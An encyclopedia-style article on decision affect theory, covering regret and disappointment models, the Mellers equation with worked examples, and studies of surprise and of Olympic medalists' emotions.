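# Decision affect theory: how surprise and what might have been shape feelings about outcomes

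## Utility, regret and disappointment before the theory

Decision affect theory is a psychological account of how people feel about the outcomes of risky choices. It starts from the observation that people can receive the same thing and feel quite differently about it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave an example in 1982. The winning number in a lottery is 865304. John holds ticket 361204, Mary holds 965304 and Peter holds 865305. All three have lost, but most people agree that Peter is the most upset.

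In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues proposed an equation in which the pleasure or pain of an outcome depends on its value to the person, on what might have happened instead, and on how surprising it was. They also proposed that people choose the risky option they expect to feel better about on average. Much of this had precursors in economics, where theorists had been adding feelings to the standard model of choice since the early 1980s.

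### Expected value and utility

The standard model grew out of games of chance. Mellers (2000) recounts in *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* that eighteenth-century French nobles asked their court mathematicians how much they should pay to play a gamble. The mathematicians answered with its expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. Someone who goes by expected value will take that gamble over a sure $45, but will never buy insurance or an ordinary lottery ticket, since both cost more than they pay back on average.

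Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that people weigh the satisfaction money brings, which he called utility, and that each additional franc adds less utility. He used a logarithmic curve, but a square root flattens similarly and makes the arithmetic easier. With a square root, $100 has a utility of 10, $45 about 6.7, and nothing 0. The gamble's 50% chance of winning gives it an expected utility of 5, so this person takes the sure $45. Leonard Savage's subjective expected utility theory (1954) replaced the given probabilities with the person's own beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Someone who feels lucky and puts the chance of winning at 70% gives the gamble a subjective expected utility of 7, and plays.

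The meaning of utility changed over time. For Bernoulli, and later Jeremy Bentham, it was a feeling. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Utility in this sense describes choices and need not involve pleasure. A has more utility than B because the person prefers A, so it would be circular to explain the preference by the utility. Psychologists now call the first idea experienced utility (how an outcome feels) and the second decision utility (what choices reveal). Theories of regret and disappointment mix the two, because they explain choices by feelings but infer the feelings from choices.

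### Regret theory

Regret and its opposite, rejoicing, come from comparing an outcome with what a different choice would have produced. Disappointment and elation come from comparing it with what else the same choice could have produced. A person who turns down a gamble and then watches it pay $100 feels regret. A person who plays and wins nothing may feel disappointment as well as regret.

Savage had already proposed a rule based on regret in 1951, in which people pick the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Someone who plays the gamble can miss out on at most $45, and someone who takes the $45 can miss out on up to $55, so the rule favors playing. Mellers and colleagues doubted that people would look only at the worst outcome.

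Regret theory, which appeared in 1982, keeps all the outcomes in view. David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility theory may seem to fail because money alone does not describe what people get from a decision. Discovering that another option would have been better is a loss too, and some people will give up money to avoid it. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed much the same theory that year. If a person receives *x* and the other option would have paid *y*, the modified utility of *x* is:

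*u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))

Here *u* is the utility of an outcome taken by itself. *R* turns the difference between the two utilities into regret if it is negative, rejoicing if it is positive, and nothing if it is zero. The person averages these modified utilities, weighting each by its probability, and picks the option with the higher average.

Suppose, for illustration, that utility equals dollars, that each dollar of shortfall subtracts 0.6 in regret and that each dollar of advantage adds 0.2 in rejoicing. Winning the gamble is then worth 100 + (0.2 × 55) = 111 and losing it is worth 0 − (0.6 × 45) = −27, for an average of 42. The sure $45 is worth 45 − (0.6 × 55) = 12 if the gamble would have won and 45 + (0.2 × 45) = 54 if it would have lost, for an average of 33. The gamble has the higher average, so the person chooses it.

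This calculation assumes complete feedback, meaning that people learn what the unchosen option would have paid. Under partial feedback they learn only the outcome of the option they chose, so someone who takes the $45 never finds out how the gamble would have turned out. If people feel no regret or rejoicing over outcomes they never learn, the sure amount is worth 45. The gamble is still worth 42, because whatever happens, anyone who plays it knows they gave up $45, so the same person with the same tastes now takes the money.

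With complete feedback, a function made of two straight lines like this one can never reverse a choice between two options. It only enlarges the gamble's $5 advantage in expected value to 9. The theory departs from expected utility only if regret grows faster than the difference that causes it. Suppose, for example, that two options depend on the roll of a die. Option A pays the number rolled, in dollars. Option B pays $1 more than the number rolled on rolls of one to five, and only $1 on a six. Both options pay each amount from $1 to $6 with equal chances, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good. But B is better by $1 on five rolls, and A is better by $5 on one. Anyone who finds a single large regret worse than five small ones should pick A.

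### Disappointment theory

Disappointment involves only one option. In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985), Bell observed that winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may leave someone much happier than receiving $10,000 as the lowest prize. Wang's *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1989) sets out Bell's model and gives a workplace example in which a $5,000 bonus delights an employee who expected none but disappoints one who expected $10,000.

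Take a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and a smaller amount *y* otherwise. Bell assumed that the person expects its average payoff and feels disappointed or elated in proportion to the gap between that average and the result. With *d* for the strength of disappointment per dollar and *e* for the strength of elation, the formulas are:

disappointment on getting *y* = *d* × *p* × (*x* − *y*)

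elation on getting *x* = *e* × (1 − *p*) × (*x* − *y*)

value of the gamble = average payoff + (*e* − *d*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*x* − *y*)

The first two lines already account for surprise. For someone who has just lost, *p* is the chance they had of winning, so the more likely the win was, the more the loss hurts.

With *d* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.2, losing the $100 gamble brings 30 units of disappointment and winning it brings 10 of elation. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so these feelings take 10 off the average payoff. That makes the gamble worth 40, and the person prefers the sure $45. Someone who values every dollar equally can therefore look cautious about money when they actually dislike being disappointed. If *d* and *e* were equal, the two feelings would cancel in the average and would not affect the choice, though the person would still feel one or the other after the result.

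Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, likewise assumed that people form an expectation and gain or lose utility when the result is better or worse. Their version can be written as *u*(*x*) + *D*(*u*(*x*) − *E*), where *E* is the option's expected utility and *D* converts the gap into elation or disappointment. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, later derived a family of such models from axioms, also using expected utility as the reference point. Tying the expectation to the gamble matters because people who could expect whatever they liked would do best to always expect the worst, so that they were never disappointed.

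The two theories differ in how the feeling depends on the gap between outcome and expectation. Bell's function is two straight lines that meet at zero, steeper for disappointment than for elation. Loomes and Sugden's is curved but symmetric, so a shortfall hurts as much as an equal surplus pleases. The table below shows how much this difference matters for a gamble on $100. Its last column uses one possible symmetric curve, in which the strength of the feeling is the square of the gap, divided by 100.

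| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Value with Bell's kinked line | Value with a symmetric curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 13.6 | 29.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 73.6 | 70.4 |

The kinked line makes every gamble worth less than its average. The symmetric curve raises the value of long shots, because a rare win produces great elation, and lowers the value of near-certainties.

Bell's formula can account for a well-known puzzle. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When both probabilities were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, 65% chose the $4,000 gamble. Expected utility theory does not allow this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. In Bell's model, the 80% gamble carries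 a serious risk of disappointment that the sure $3,000 lacks, while in the second pair a person expects to win nothing either way. Wang calculates that the model predicts both majority choices if *d* exceeds *e* by between about 0.31 and 0.65.

A two-stage version of the puzzle is even harder for expected utility theory to explain. Players first face a 75% chance of leaving the game with nothing. Those who survive will get either $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. The overall chances of winning are again 25% and 20%, yet 78% of 141 people picked the $3,000. Wang explains this by proposing that people who imagine surviving the first stage also imagine their hopes rising. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants about their hopes.

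### Norm theory and near misses

None of these formulas explains why Peter feels worse than John, because their tickets had the same chance of winning the same prize. Kahneman and Dale Miller addressed such cases with norm theory (1986), which Mellers and colleagues drew on. In norm theory, an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it has happened. The more easily people can imagine a different outcome, the more abnormal the event seems, and abnormal events provoke stronger feelings.

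Kahneman and Tversky's story of two travelers works the same way. One misses a flight by five minutes and the other by thirty. According to Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, 96% of participants expected the first to feel worse. Wu and colleagues also tested near misses with real bets, on a wheel of fortune whose spinner sometimes stopped 1.8 degrees short of a jackpot or a large penalty, or just past one. Although players won and lost nothing on these spins, they felt less lucky after almost hitting the jackpot and luckier after almost hitting the penalty. The players rated their luck, not their pleasure, so the link to feelings is indirect. But in the first experiment, with 51 Cambridge students, near misses changed luck ratings most among those whose pleasure in a separate gambling task depended most on the unchosen gamble's payoff.

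Decision affect theory quantifies one kind of abnormality, improbability. Its equation has no separate term for closeness like Peter's.

### Regret theory as a theory of choice

Regret theory has a mixed record, but there is good evidence that anticipated regret affects decisions. Mellers describes a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron in which women who anticipated regret over a child dying from a vaccine were less likely to vaccinate, even when the disease was much more dangerous. In another study, consumers who imagined an unfamiliar product breaking down after they bought it became more likely to buy a familiar one. Mellers also credits regret theories with describing how an option's appeal depends on the other options available, which most rival theories cannot do.

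The theory's more specific predictions have held up less well. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, estimated how much people would pay to avoid regret. Participants were mostly averse to regret, but they did not show the attitudes to risk that the theory implies. Laciana and Weber, in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, examined the common consequence effect, in which changing an outcome that two options share alters which one people prefer. They found that the regret part of the correction to utility must curve upward and the disappointment part must curve downward to fit this pattern, whereas Bell used straight lines for both.

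Feedback offers a more direct test, because people who care about regret should choose differently when they expect to learn the outcome of the option they rejected. Mellers cites experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues in which the wish to avoid regret made people more cautious or more daring, depending on what they were going to learn. Robert Josephs and colleagues found in 1992 that people with low self-esteem tried to avoid regret only when they expected complete feedback, while feedback made no difference to the choices of people with high self-esteem.

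At least nine studies have compared choices between a gamble and a sure amount with and without feedback. Feedback generally leads people to take somewhat more risk, though the effect is often small and its direction varies. Regret cannot be the only reason, because risk-taking also rises under partial feedback, where people can avoid learning the gamble's outcome by taking the sure amount. Curiosity about that outcome would explain this better. Under complete feedback, the increase is larger when the gamble is likely to pay its best prize. This does look like an effect of regret, since the sure amount would then usually turn out to be the worse choice.

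Some apparent regret effects may come from the way a problem is laid out. Experimenters who test regret theory often show the same two gambles with their outcomes paired in different ways, as in the die example, and look for a change in preference. Changing the pairs can also change how many columns a prize fills in the table of outcomes. A $10 prize on lottery tickets 1 to 30 fills one column if the other option pays the same amount on all thirty. If the other option pays one amount on tickets 1 to 15 and another on 16 to 30, the $10 appears twice, with a 15% chance each time. People who overweight small chances will find the split version more attractive, so their choices will shift even if they feel no regret. Economists call this event-splitting. Experimenters have to hold the number of columns constant before they can count a shift in preference as evidence for regret.

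It is therefore hard to tell from choices alone whether regret caused them, because aversion to disappointment, curiosity or an oddly drawn table can each push people toward the option that regret would also favor. Mellers and colleagues pointed out that regret and disappointment theorists had postulated emotions and assumed that they influence choice, but had never measured them directly. Mellers's group began its own experiments by having people play gambles one at a time and asking them after each result how they felt.

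## How the theory computes a feeling

Suppose a gamble can pay either *a* or *b*, and it pays *a*. Decision affect theory predicts how the player will rate the outcome with this equation:

*R* = *J*[*u*(*a*) + *d*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) × (1 − *s*(*a*))]

The first term in the bracket, *u*(*a*), is the utility of what the player got. The function *d* compares that utility with the utility of what the same gamble could have paid instead. Its value is positive (elation) if *a* is the better of the two outcomes and negative (disappointment) if *a* is the worse. The theory multiplies this value by the surprise weight, 1 − *s*(*a*), where *s*(*a*) is the player's subjective probability of getting *a*. If the player was certain of *a*, the surprise weight is zero and the feeling depends only on *u*(*a*). *J* is a linear function that converts the bracketed total into a number on a rating scale.

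Surprise affects the comparison between outcomes but not the utility. An unexpected loss can therefore feel better than an expected one if the alternative was a bigger loss.

In 1997, Mellers and colleagues estimated these quantities from people's ratings of gambles with two possible outcomes. The utility was 16.54 for winning $8 and −16.23 for losing $8. The function *d* took two values, +29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse. A stated chance of 20% corresponded to a subjective probability of .33, and 80% to .64. *J* multiplied the bracket by 0.71 and added 0.72. The table applies these numbers to an $8 loss when the other possible outcome was losing $32, and to an $8 win when the other was winning $32.

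| Outcome | Stated chance | Bracket | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $8, avoid losing $32 | 80% | −16.23 + (29 × .36) = −5.8 | −3.4 |
| Lose $8, avoid losing $32 | 20% | −16.23 + (29 × .67) = 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Win $8, miss winning $32 | 80% | 16.54 − (41 × .36) = 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Win $8, miss winning $32 | 20% | 16.54 − (41 × .67) = −10.9 | −7.0 |

The likely loss gets a rating of about −3 and the unlikely win about −7, so the loss feels slightly better. If both had been likely, the win would have felt better, with a rating of 2.0 compared with −3.4 for the loss. All these ratings are close to neutral on a scale from −50 to 50.

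Under complete feedback, the equation gains a third term for the unchosen gamble's outcome, *c*:

*R* = *J*[*u*(*a*) + *d*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) × (1 − *s*(*a*)) + *r*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*)) × (1 − *s*(*a*)*s*(*c*))]

The function *r* gives regret or rejoicing, and its weight reflects how surprising it was for *a* and *c* to occur together. If the two gambles are independent, the probability of both outcomes is *s*(*a*) times *s*(*c*). If each outcome has a subjective probability of .5, the regret comparison gets a weight of .75 and the disappointment comparison a weight of .5. Two events are never more likely to happen together than either is alone, so regret always gets at least as much weight as disappointment.

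In her 2000 review, Mellers wrote the regret weight as (1 − *s*(*a*)) × (1 − *s*(*c*)) instead. The two versions differ most when the outcome is certain. Someone who takes a certain $45 has an *s*(*a*) of 1, so the review's formula predicts no regret even if the gamble they turned down pays $100. In the equation above, the weight is 1 − *s*(*c*), which is large if the gamble was unlikely to pay.

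### The link to prediction error

The disappointment term resembles a prediction error, the difference between what someone received and what they expected on average. The two are the same if *d* simply returns the difference between the utilities and the subjective probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one. The gamble's expected utility is then *s*(*a*)*u*(*a*) + (1 − *s*(*a*))*u*(*b*), and subtracting this from the utility of the outcome gives:

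*u*(*a*) − [*s*(*a*)*u*(*a*) + (1 − *s*(*a*))*u*(*b*)] = (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) × (1 − *s*(*a*))

The right-hand side is the comparison multiplied by the surprise weight. In a gamble with a 20% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, where utility equals dollars, the average payoff is $20, so a winner's prediction error is 80. The theory's calculation also gives 80, because the difference between $100 and nothing is multiplied by a surprise weight of .8. If *d* is a line with a steeper slope for shortfalls, this product becomes Bell's formula for disappointment and elation.

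The two-valued *d* in the worked example is a step function, which does not match a prediction error but fitted most of the gambling data better than a line. With a step function, winning $8 is equally disappointing whether the player missed $16 or $32, as long as the chances were the same. A prediction error would be larger when the player missed $32.

Even so, the step function keeps part of the prediction error. Suppose both steps have size one and the better outcome had probability *p*. The comparison term is then 1 − *p* after the better outcome and −*p* after the worse. Both values equal the result, scored as one for the better outcome and zero for the worse, minus *p*. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, call this a probability prediction error. A reward prediction error also depends on the size of the prize.

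In one study, 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars and reported every few races how happy they were. The screen showed the prize for each car, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Happiness followed the probability prediction error more closely than the reward prediction error, whether the better car stayed the same or changed every 20 races. A step function would predict this. But the prizes were random and gave no information about the next race. Earlier studies in which people had nothing to learn had explained happiness with reward prediction errors, so the result may not apply to gambles with stated chances.

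### The 1997 experiments

Mellers and colleagues first tested the equation on gambles that people had not chosen. In the first experiment, 67 Berkeley students watched a pointer spin on a pie chart and rated their feelings about the result from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). Half of the gambles offered a win between $5.40 and $56.70, and the other half carried a loss in the same range. The other outcome was always zero, and the listed chances ranged from 9% to 94%.

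Winning $56.70 got an average rating of 46 when it was unlikely and 36 when it was likely. Losing the same amount got −45 when it was unlikely and −35 when it was likely. Surprise could matter more than the amount. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70, and an unexpected loss of $17.50 hurt more than an expected loss of $31.50. Most of the students showed these reversals in their own ratings. Getting nothing felt good to people who had avoided a loss and bad to those who had missed a win. Both feelings were stronger when the amount at stake was larger and when the person had been less likely to get nothing.

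The second experiment, with 47 people, replaced the zeros with other wins and losses of $8, $16 or $32. When both outcomes were equally likely, people rated winning $8 at 26 if the alternative was losing $32 and at 0 if it was winning $32. They rated losing $8 at 3 and −26, respectively, for the same two alternatives. So they felt slightly better about losing $8 when they could have lost $32 than about winning $8 when they could have won $32.

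People responded to the alternative differently in the two experiments. In the first, its effect on their feelings grew with the gap between the two outcomes, and the best-fitting *d* was only slightly curved. In the second, it mattered mainly whether the outcome was the better or the worse of the two, so Mellers and colleagues used a step function for *d* instead. They suggested that people may pay more attention to what they missed when they get nothing. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the ratings, and the theory does not specify in advance which shape *d* will take.

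The second experiment also included gambles with three outcomes. People who lost $20 were very unhappy if they could have lost only $4 or $8, and mildly happy if they could have lost $32 or $40. To fit these ratings, Mellers and colleagues compared the result with each of the other two outcomes and gave both comparisons the same surprise weight, regardless of how likely each alternative was. They acknowledged that a very unlikely alternative might have little effect, in which case the equation would need to change.

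The equation explained more than 99% of the variance in the average ratings in both experiments. The fit is very close, but it took 20 estimated parameters to fit 100 averages in the first experiment and another 20 to fit 156 in the second. The parameters included the utilities and the subjective probabilities, which nobody measured separately. Averaging also hides differences between people.

A more serious problem is that the unlikely outcomes occurred too often. To collect a rating of every outcome, the experimenters showed each two-outcome gamble twice and made the pointer stop once on each outcome. An outcome with a stated chance of 9% therefore came up as often as its 91% alternative. Anyone who noticed had good reason to distrust the stated chances. In the first experiment, the estimated subjective probabilities were .32 for a stated 9% and .64 for a stated 94%. Mellers and colleagues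 interpreted this as the familiar tendency to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, but distrust could produce the same pattern. If people did distrust the stated chances, the experiments probably underestimated the effect of real surprise.

The gambles also did not pay the amounts shown. Participants in the first experiment heard that their total would decide their pay, but that they could win at most $8 or lose at most $6, so a $56.70 win could not have been paid in full. In the end everyone got $6, and no one seemed to notice a discrepancy between the payment and their actual total. Everyone in the second experiment got $12. Participants' strong ratings may show that they cared about the outcomes, or just that they saved the ends of the scale for the largest amounts.

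### Why disappointment outweighs elation

In the 1997 estimates, disappointment had a larger effect than elation. The steps in the worked example, 29 for elation and −41 for disappointment, came from gambles with two outcomes. For gambles with three outcomes, the steps were 8 and −15. Disappointment was thus about 1.4 times as strong as elation with two outcomes and 1.9 times as strong with three. The same people rated both kinds of gamble, so it is hard to treat the steps as fixed features of a person, and estimates from one kind of gamble cannot simply be reused to predict ratings of another. Mellers reports that the asymmetry almost always appeared when the theory was fitted to data, and that regret likewise had a larger effect than rejoicing.

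The elation and disappointment steps can be estimated separately only if the gambles vary in probability. If every gamble had the same probability, a larger elation step and a smaller disappointment step would fit the ratings equally well, because the estimated utilities could shift to compensate. When people won $32 and avoided losing $32, their average rating rose from 32 to 38 as the chance of winning fell from 80% to 20%. When they lost $32 and missed winning $32, their average rating fell from −31 to −40 as the chance of losing fell from 80% to 20%. The estimated steps reproduce these changes of 6 and 9 points almost exactly, but a 3-point difference is weak evidence that the two steps differ in size.

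This asymmetry resembles loss aversion, the idea in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory that losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases. Mellers distinguishes the two because loss aversion concerns actual losses, whereas the asymmetry in *d* concerns falling short of an alternative, which can happen to someone who has won money. In the worked example, the utilities of an $8 win and an $8 loss are almost the same size, 16.54 and −16.23. This is not evidence against loss aversion, because adding 5 to every utility and subtracting 3.55 from the constant in *J* would leave every predicted rating unchanged.

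### Regret in the 1999 experiments

In *Emotion-based choice* (1999), Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov showed participants two gambles side by side as pie charts and let them pick the one they preferred. Under partial feedback a spinner turned only on the chosen gamble, while under complete feedback spinners turned on both. In some of this work the outcomes were hypothetical, and people rated how they would have felt if the money had been real.

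Ratings fell when the unchosen gamble paid more, and Mellers reports that this regret usually outweighed disappointment about the chosen gamble's other outcome. The effects combined when both comparisons were unfavorable or both were favorable. An $8 loss was very painful if the chosen gamble could have paid $32 and the other gamble did pay $32, but slightly pleasant if both alternatives were losses of $32.

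Mellers suggests that regret may be stronger than disappointment because people control which gamble they choose. The equation can represent this with a larger *r*, but regret also has a larger surprise weight, so it would be stronger even if *r* and *d* were identical. A difference in ratings alone therefore cannot show how much of regret's extra strength comes from feeling responsible.

Surprise worked in the same direction as in 1997. The less likely an outcome was, the stronger the feeling people expected from it.

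A later experiment with 20 people in Lyon also found regret to be stronger than disappointment, but it gave a reason to question adding the two comparisons together. Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli (2016), in *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment*, used a similar task with wins and losses of 5 or 20 euros and tracked where participants looked. Participants gave an average rating of −21.4 to results that were worse than the unchosen gamble's under complete feedback, compared with −17.4 for results that were worse than the chosen gamble's other outcome under partial feedback. There was no such difference for good results.

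Under complete feedback, each extra euro from the unchosen gamble lowered ratings by 0.52 points, while each extra euro in the chosen gamble's other outcome lowered them by 0.18. People looked at the unchosen gamble's result in 78% of trials and at the chosen gamble's other outcome in 45%. Bault and colleagues took this to mean that people largely stop comparing their result with the chosen gamble's other outcome once they can compare it with the unchosen gamble's result. If so, *d* should shrink under complete feedback, but the equation leaves that term unchanged. However, the two amounts tended to rise and fall together, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much disappointment remained.

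More recent work has tried to separate these components in tasks where people learn the odds by playing. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between two images and showed them the rewards from both. The researchers then estimated how much the reward, prediction error and comparison with the unchosen image each contributed to the ratings. These three factors correspond roughly to *u*, *d* (when *d* is linear) and *r*.

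Reward, prediction error and comparison with the unchosen image all contributed to how people felt in both studies that tested this. In the first, with 79 people after exclusions, prediction error accounted for about 50% of the pattern, the comparison for 24% and reward for 18%. In the second, with 191 people, reward accounted for 71%, the comparison for 9% and prediction error for 4%. The first study asked people how they felt in general, while the second asked how a particular choice or outcome made them feel. Parr and colleagues think the second question drew attention to the money and away from what else might have happened. The payoffs also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

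## Expectations and surprise in medals, tests and daily life

In a gambling experiment, a pie chart shows people what else they could have won, but outside the laboratory they have to imagine the alternative themselves. A runner who comes second could compare her result with winning, with coming fourth or with the place she expected, and the theory predicts a different feeling in each case. Psychologists have studied Olympic medalists to find out which comparison people make.

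### Silver and bronze medalists

Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995), in *When less is more*, had students watch television footage of the 1992 Summer Olympics and judge how happy the medalists looked. Bronze medalists looked happier on average than silver medalists, both right after their events and on the medal stand. Medvec and colleagues attributed this to category-based comparison, in which people compare their result with what lies across the nearest important boundary. On this account, silver medalists think about gold because only one athlete wins it, while bronze medalists think about fourth place because it brings no medal.

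The rival explanation is that athletes compare their finish with the one they expected. McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005), in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes*, used this comparison in their version of the equation and argued that silver medalists are more often disappointed because they had hoped for more. Medvec and colleagues had already looked for an effect of expectations, using *Sports Illustrated* magazine's predictions for 1992, and had found none. But the correlation between those predictions and who actually won silver and bronze was only .25, compared with .47 for the magazine's predictions in 2000. If the 1992 predictions were also a poor guide to what the athletes expected, Medvec and colleagues could have missed a real effect.

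McGraw and colleagues did the same with footage of the 2000 Sydney Games. They asked 26 students with no interest in sports to rate 90 silent clips from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). Gold medalists averaged 7.9, silver medalists 6.6, bronze medalists 6.3 and athletes without a medal 4.3. Athletes looked happier when they had done better than the magazine predicted, and bronze medalists who had not been expected to win a medal looked happier than silver medalists who had been favorites for gold. Ratings still depended much more on the athlete's finish than on the gap between finish and prediction. Eta squared, which reflects how much of the variation in ratings is associated with a factor, was .23 for the finish and .05 for the gap.

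Only 12 of the clips showed bronze medalists, so the small difference between silver and bronze is not very informative. McGraw and colleagues also left out silver medalists who had just lost a match and bronze medalists who had just won one, as happens in boxing and basketball. These athletes may just be reacting to their last match. Without them, the bronze medalists' advantage in the 1992 footage shrinks but does not disappear.

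In a second study, 77 students judged how imaginary athletes would feel, given their finish, the finish they had expected and how strongly they had expected it. The fitted utilities were 99.9 for gold, 87.3 for silver, 78.6 for bronze and 63.9 for fourth place. The biggest drop is between bronze and fourth, so category boundaries may matter because they change the value of the result itself, even if athletes compare it with their expectations. The equation explained 98% of the variance in the average judgments, but it fitted 48 averages with 14 parameters, including a separate utility for expecting each finish. The utility was 120.4 for expecting gold and 99.9 for winning it, which oddly implies that a favorite who wins gold has fallen short of expectations.

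In the third study, McGraw and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other and asked people about their own feelings. They gave 126 students a practice test and then a real one with cash prizes. After the practice test, they told some students that they had scored in the top 10%, which would win $7 on the real test, and others that they had scored between the 50th and 60th percentiles, which would win nothing. The rest got no feedback. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone a prize of $3 or $2. The $3 prize was just below the $7 category and the $2 prize was just above nothing, much like silver and bronze medals.

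The $3 winners were happier than the $2 winners, even among students who had received no practice score. If category boundaries determined the comparison, the reverse should have been true. Expectations reversed the order in one case, when students who won $2 after expecting nothing felt better than those who won $3 after expecting $7. The prize and the expectation each had an effect size of .07. The study is better evidence than the Olympic footage that people compare outcomes with their expectations, because chance decided what each student expected. But a few dollars may not create a boundary as meaningful as the one between a medal and no medal.

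### Later studies of medalists

Matsumoto and Willingham (2006), in *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, coded the facial movements of 84 judo athletes at the 2004 Athens Games. Gold and bronze medalists tended to smile with their eyes as well as their mouths, while silver medalists who had just lost the final showed sadness, contempt or no emotion. However, bronze medalists in judo win their last match and silver medalists lose theirs, a situation that McGraw and colleagues excluded.

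Track and field largely avoids the problem, because the finalists all compete for the same medals. Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, used software to measure expressions in medal-ceremony photographs from 2000 to 2016. The photographs showed 413 athletes from 142 track and field events, according to The Gazette. Bronze medalists looked happier than silver medalists on average, and athletes who had beaten *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions were more likely to smile whatever medal they won. Hedgcock and colleagues concluded that comparisons with expectations and with other possible results both play a part.

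Silver and bronze medalists do not always differ in how happy they look, though. Allen, Knipler and Chan (2019), in *Happiness and counterfactual thinking at the 2016 Summer Olympic Games*, had 20 students rate photographs of 156 winners of each medal and found that silver and bronze medalists looked about equally happy. They also collected 192 quotations from news reports, in which silver medalists talked more than bronze medalists about how things could have gone better. Silver medalists may think more about what they missed without looking any less happy.

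If people compare themselves with the nearest category, the margin of victory or defeat should matter. Kudrna, Kavetsos and colleagues tested this in *Without my Medal on my Mind*. They had 756 people watch five-second clips of British medalists at the 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games and rate how happy the athletes looked from 0 to 10. Silver medalists who had finished relatively close to gold averaged 6.06, compared with 6.28 for those closer to bronze, which fits the idea that they were thinking about gold. But bronze medalists who had only just beaten fourth place averaged 5.90, compared with 6.20 for those with more to spare. If relief at winning any medal explained their happiness, those who had nearly missed one should have looked happier.

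These differences are small, and each group contained only 12 to 18 athletes. Kudrna and colleagues accounted for each person rating many clips, but not for the possibility that a few unusually cheerful or gloomy athletes had shifted a group's average. They also cite a 2004 study by Gilbert and colleagues in which commuters who had missed a train by about one minute felt no more regret than those who had missed it by about five. Other people had predicted a difference, as people did for the two travelers who missed their flights, so people may overestimate how much a near miss hurts.

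A near miss can be encouraging. McGraw and colleagues describe a study of basketball playoffs in which players, coaches and the media tended to see a close loss as a good sign early in a series but a bad sign in the last game. The theory's equation always treats a better alternative as disappointing, so it cannot explain why an early close loss seemed like a good sign.

All the medalist studies infer feelings from how athletes look. In The Conversation's *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*, two of the researchers behind the track and field study warn that people can fake smiles for the cameras or smile because they feel awkward. The evidence shows that athletes' expectations affect their expressions, but not that bronze medalists are generally happier than silver medalists.

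### Surprise and the pleasure of being right

Decision affect theory predicts that surprise makes good news feel better and bad news feel worse. Consistency theories, which go back to work by Leon Festinger and Fritz Heider in the 1950s, predict that surprise makes both feel worse. They hold that people dislike having their expectations contradicted because it suggests that they cannot predict what will happen.

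A 1963 experiment by Carlsmith and Aronson seemed to support consistency theories. Participants learned to predict from cues whether the next liquid they tasted would be bitter or sweet, earning 50 cents for each correct prediction and losing a dollar for each wrong one. Bitter liquids tasted more bitter when they were unexpected, and sweet liquids tasted less sweet. But Shepperd and McNulty (2002) pointed out in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* that even an unexpected sweet taste was unwelcome, because it meant losing a dollar.

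Shepperd and McNulty compared the two theories in situations where there was no penalty for being wrong. They first asked 53 students how a student would feel about an exam grade, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer for an A was 6.8 if the student had expected a C and 5.7 if he had expected an A. For a C, it was 1.9 if he had expected an A and 3.5 if he had expected a C. Another 24 students ranked four outcomes of a pay review. Nearly all put an unexpectedly large raise first, and all put an unexpectedly small one last.

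These were predictions about feelings, so the third study gave people news about themselves. An experimenter in a white coat told 90 students about a fictitious enzyme deficiency that could lead to serious disease of the pancreas. Half heard that students were at high risk and half that they were at low risk. They then took a saliva test and received a made-up result. Their average mood afterward, on a scale from 6 to 42 and adjusted for their mood at the start, was as follows:

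| Result | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| Bad news | 23.3 | 20.1 |

Surprise improved people's mood after good news and worsened it after bad news, as decision affect theory predicts. Lingering worry cannot explain this, because students told they were at high risk ended up in a better mood than the others whichever result they received. However, the effect was about the same size for good and bad news, while the 1997 estimates, in which disappointment outweighs elation, would suggest a larger effect for bad news.

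Coughlan and Connolly (2001), in *Predicting Affective Responses to Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar effect at a bowling alley. They asked 127 bowlers what score they expected and how they would feel about various scores, then asked them after the game how they felt. Surprising scores produced stronger feelings, and surprise had a larger effect than the bowlers had predicted.

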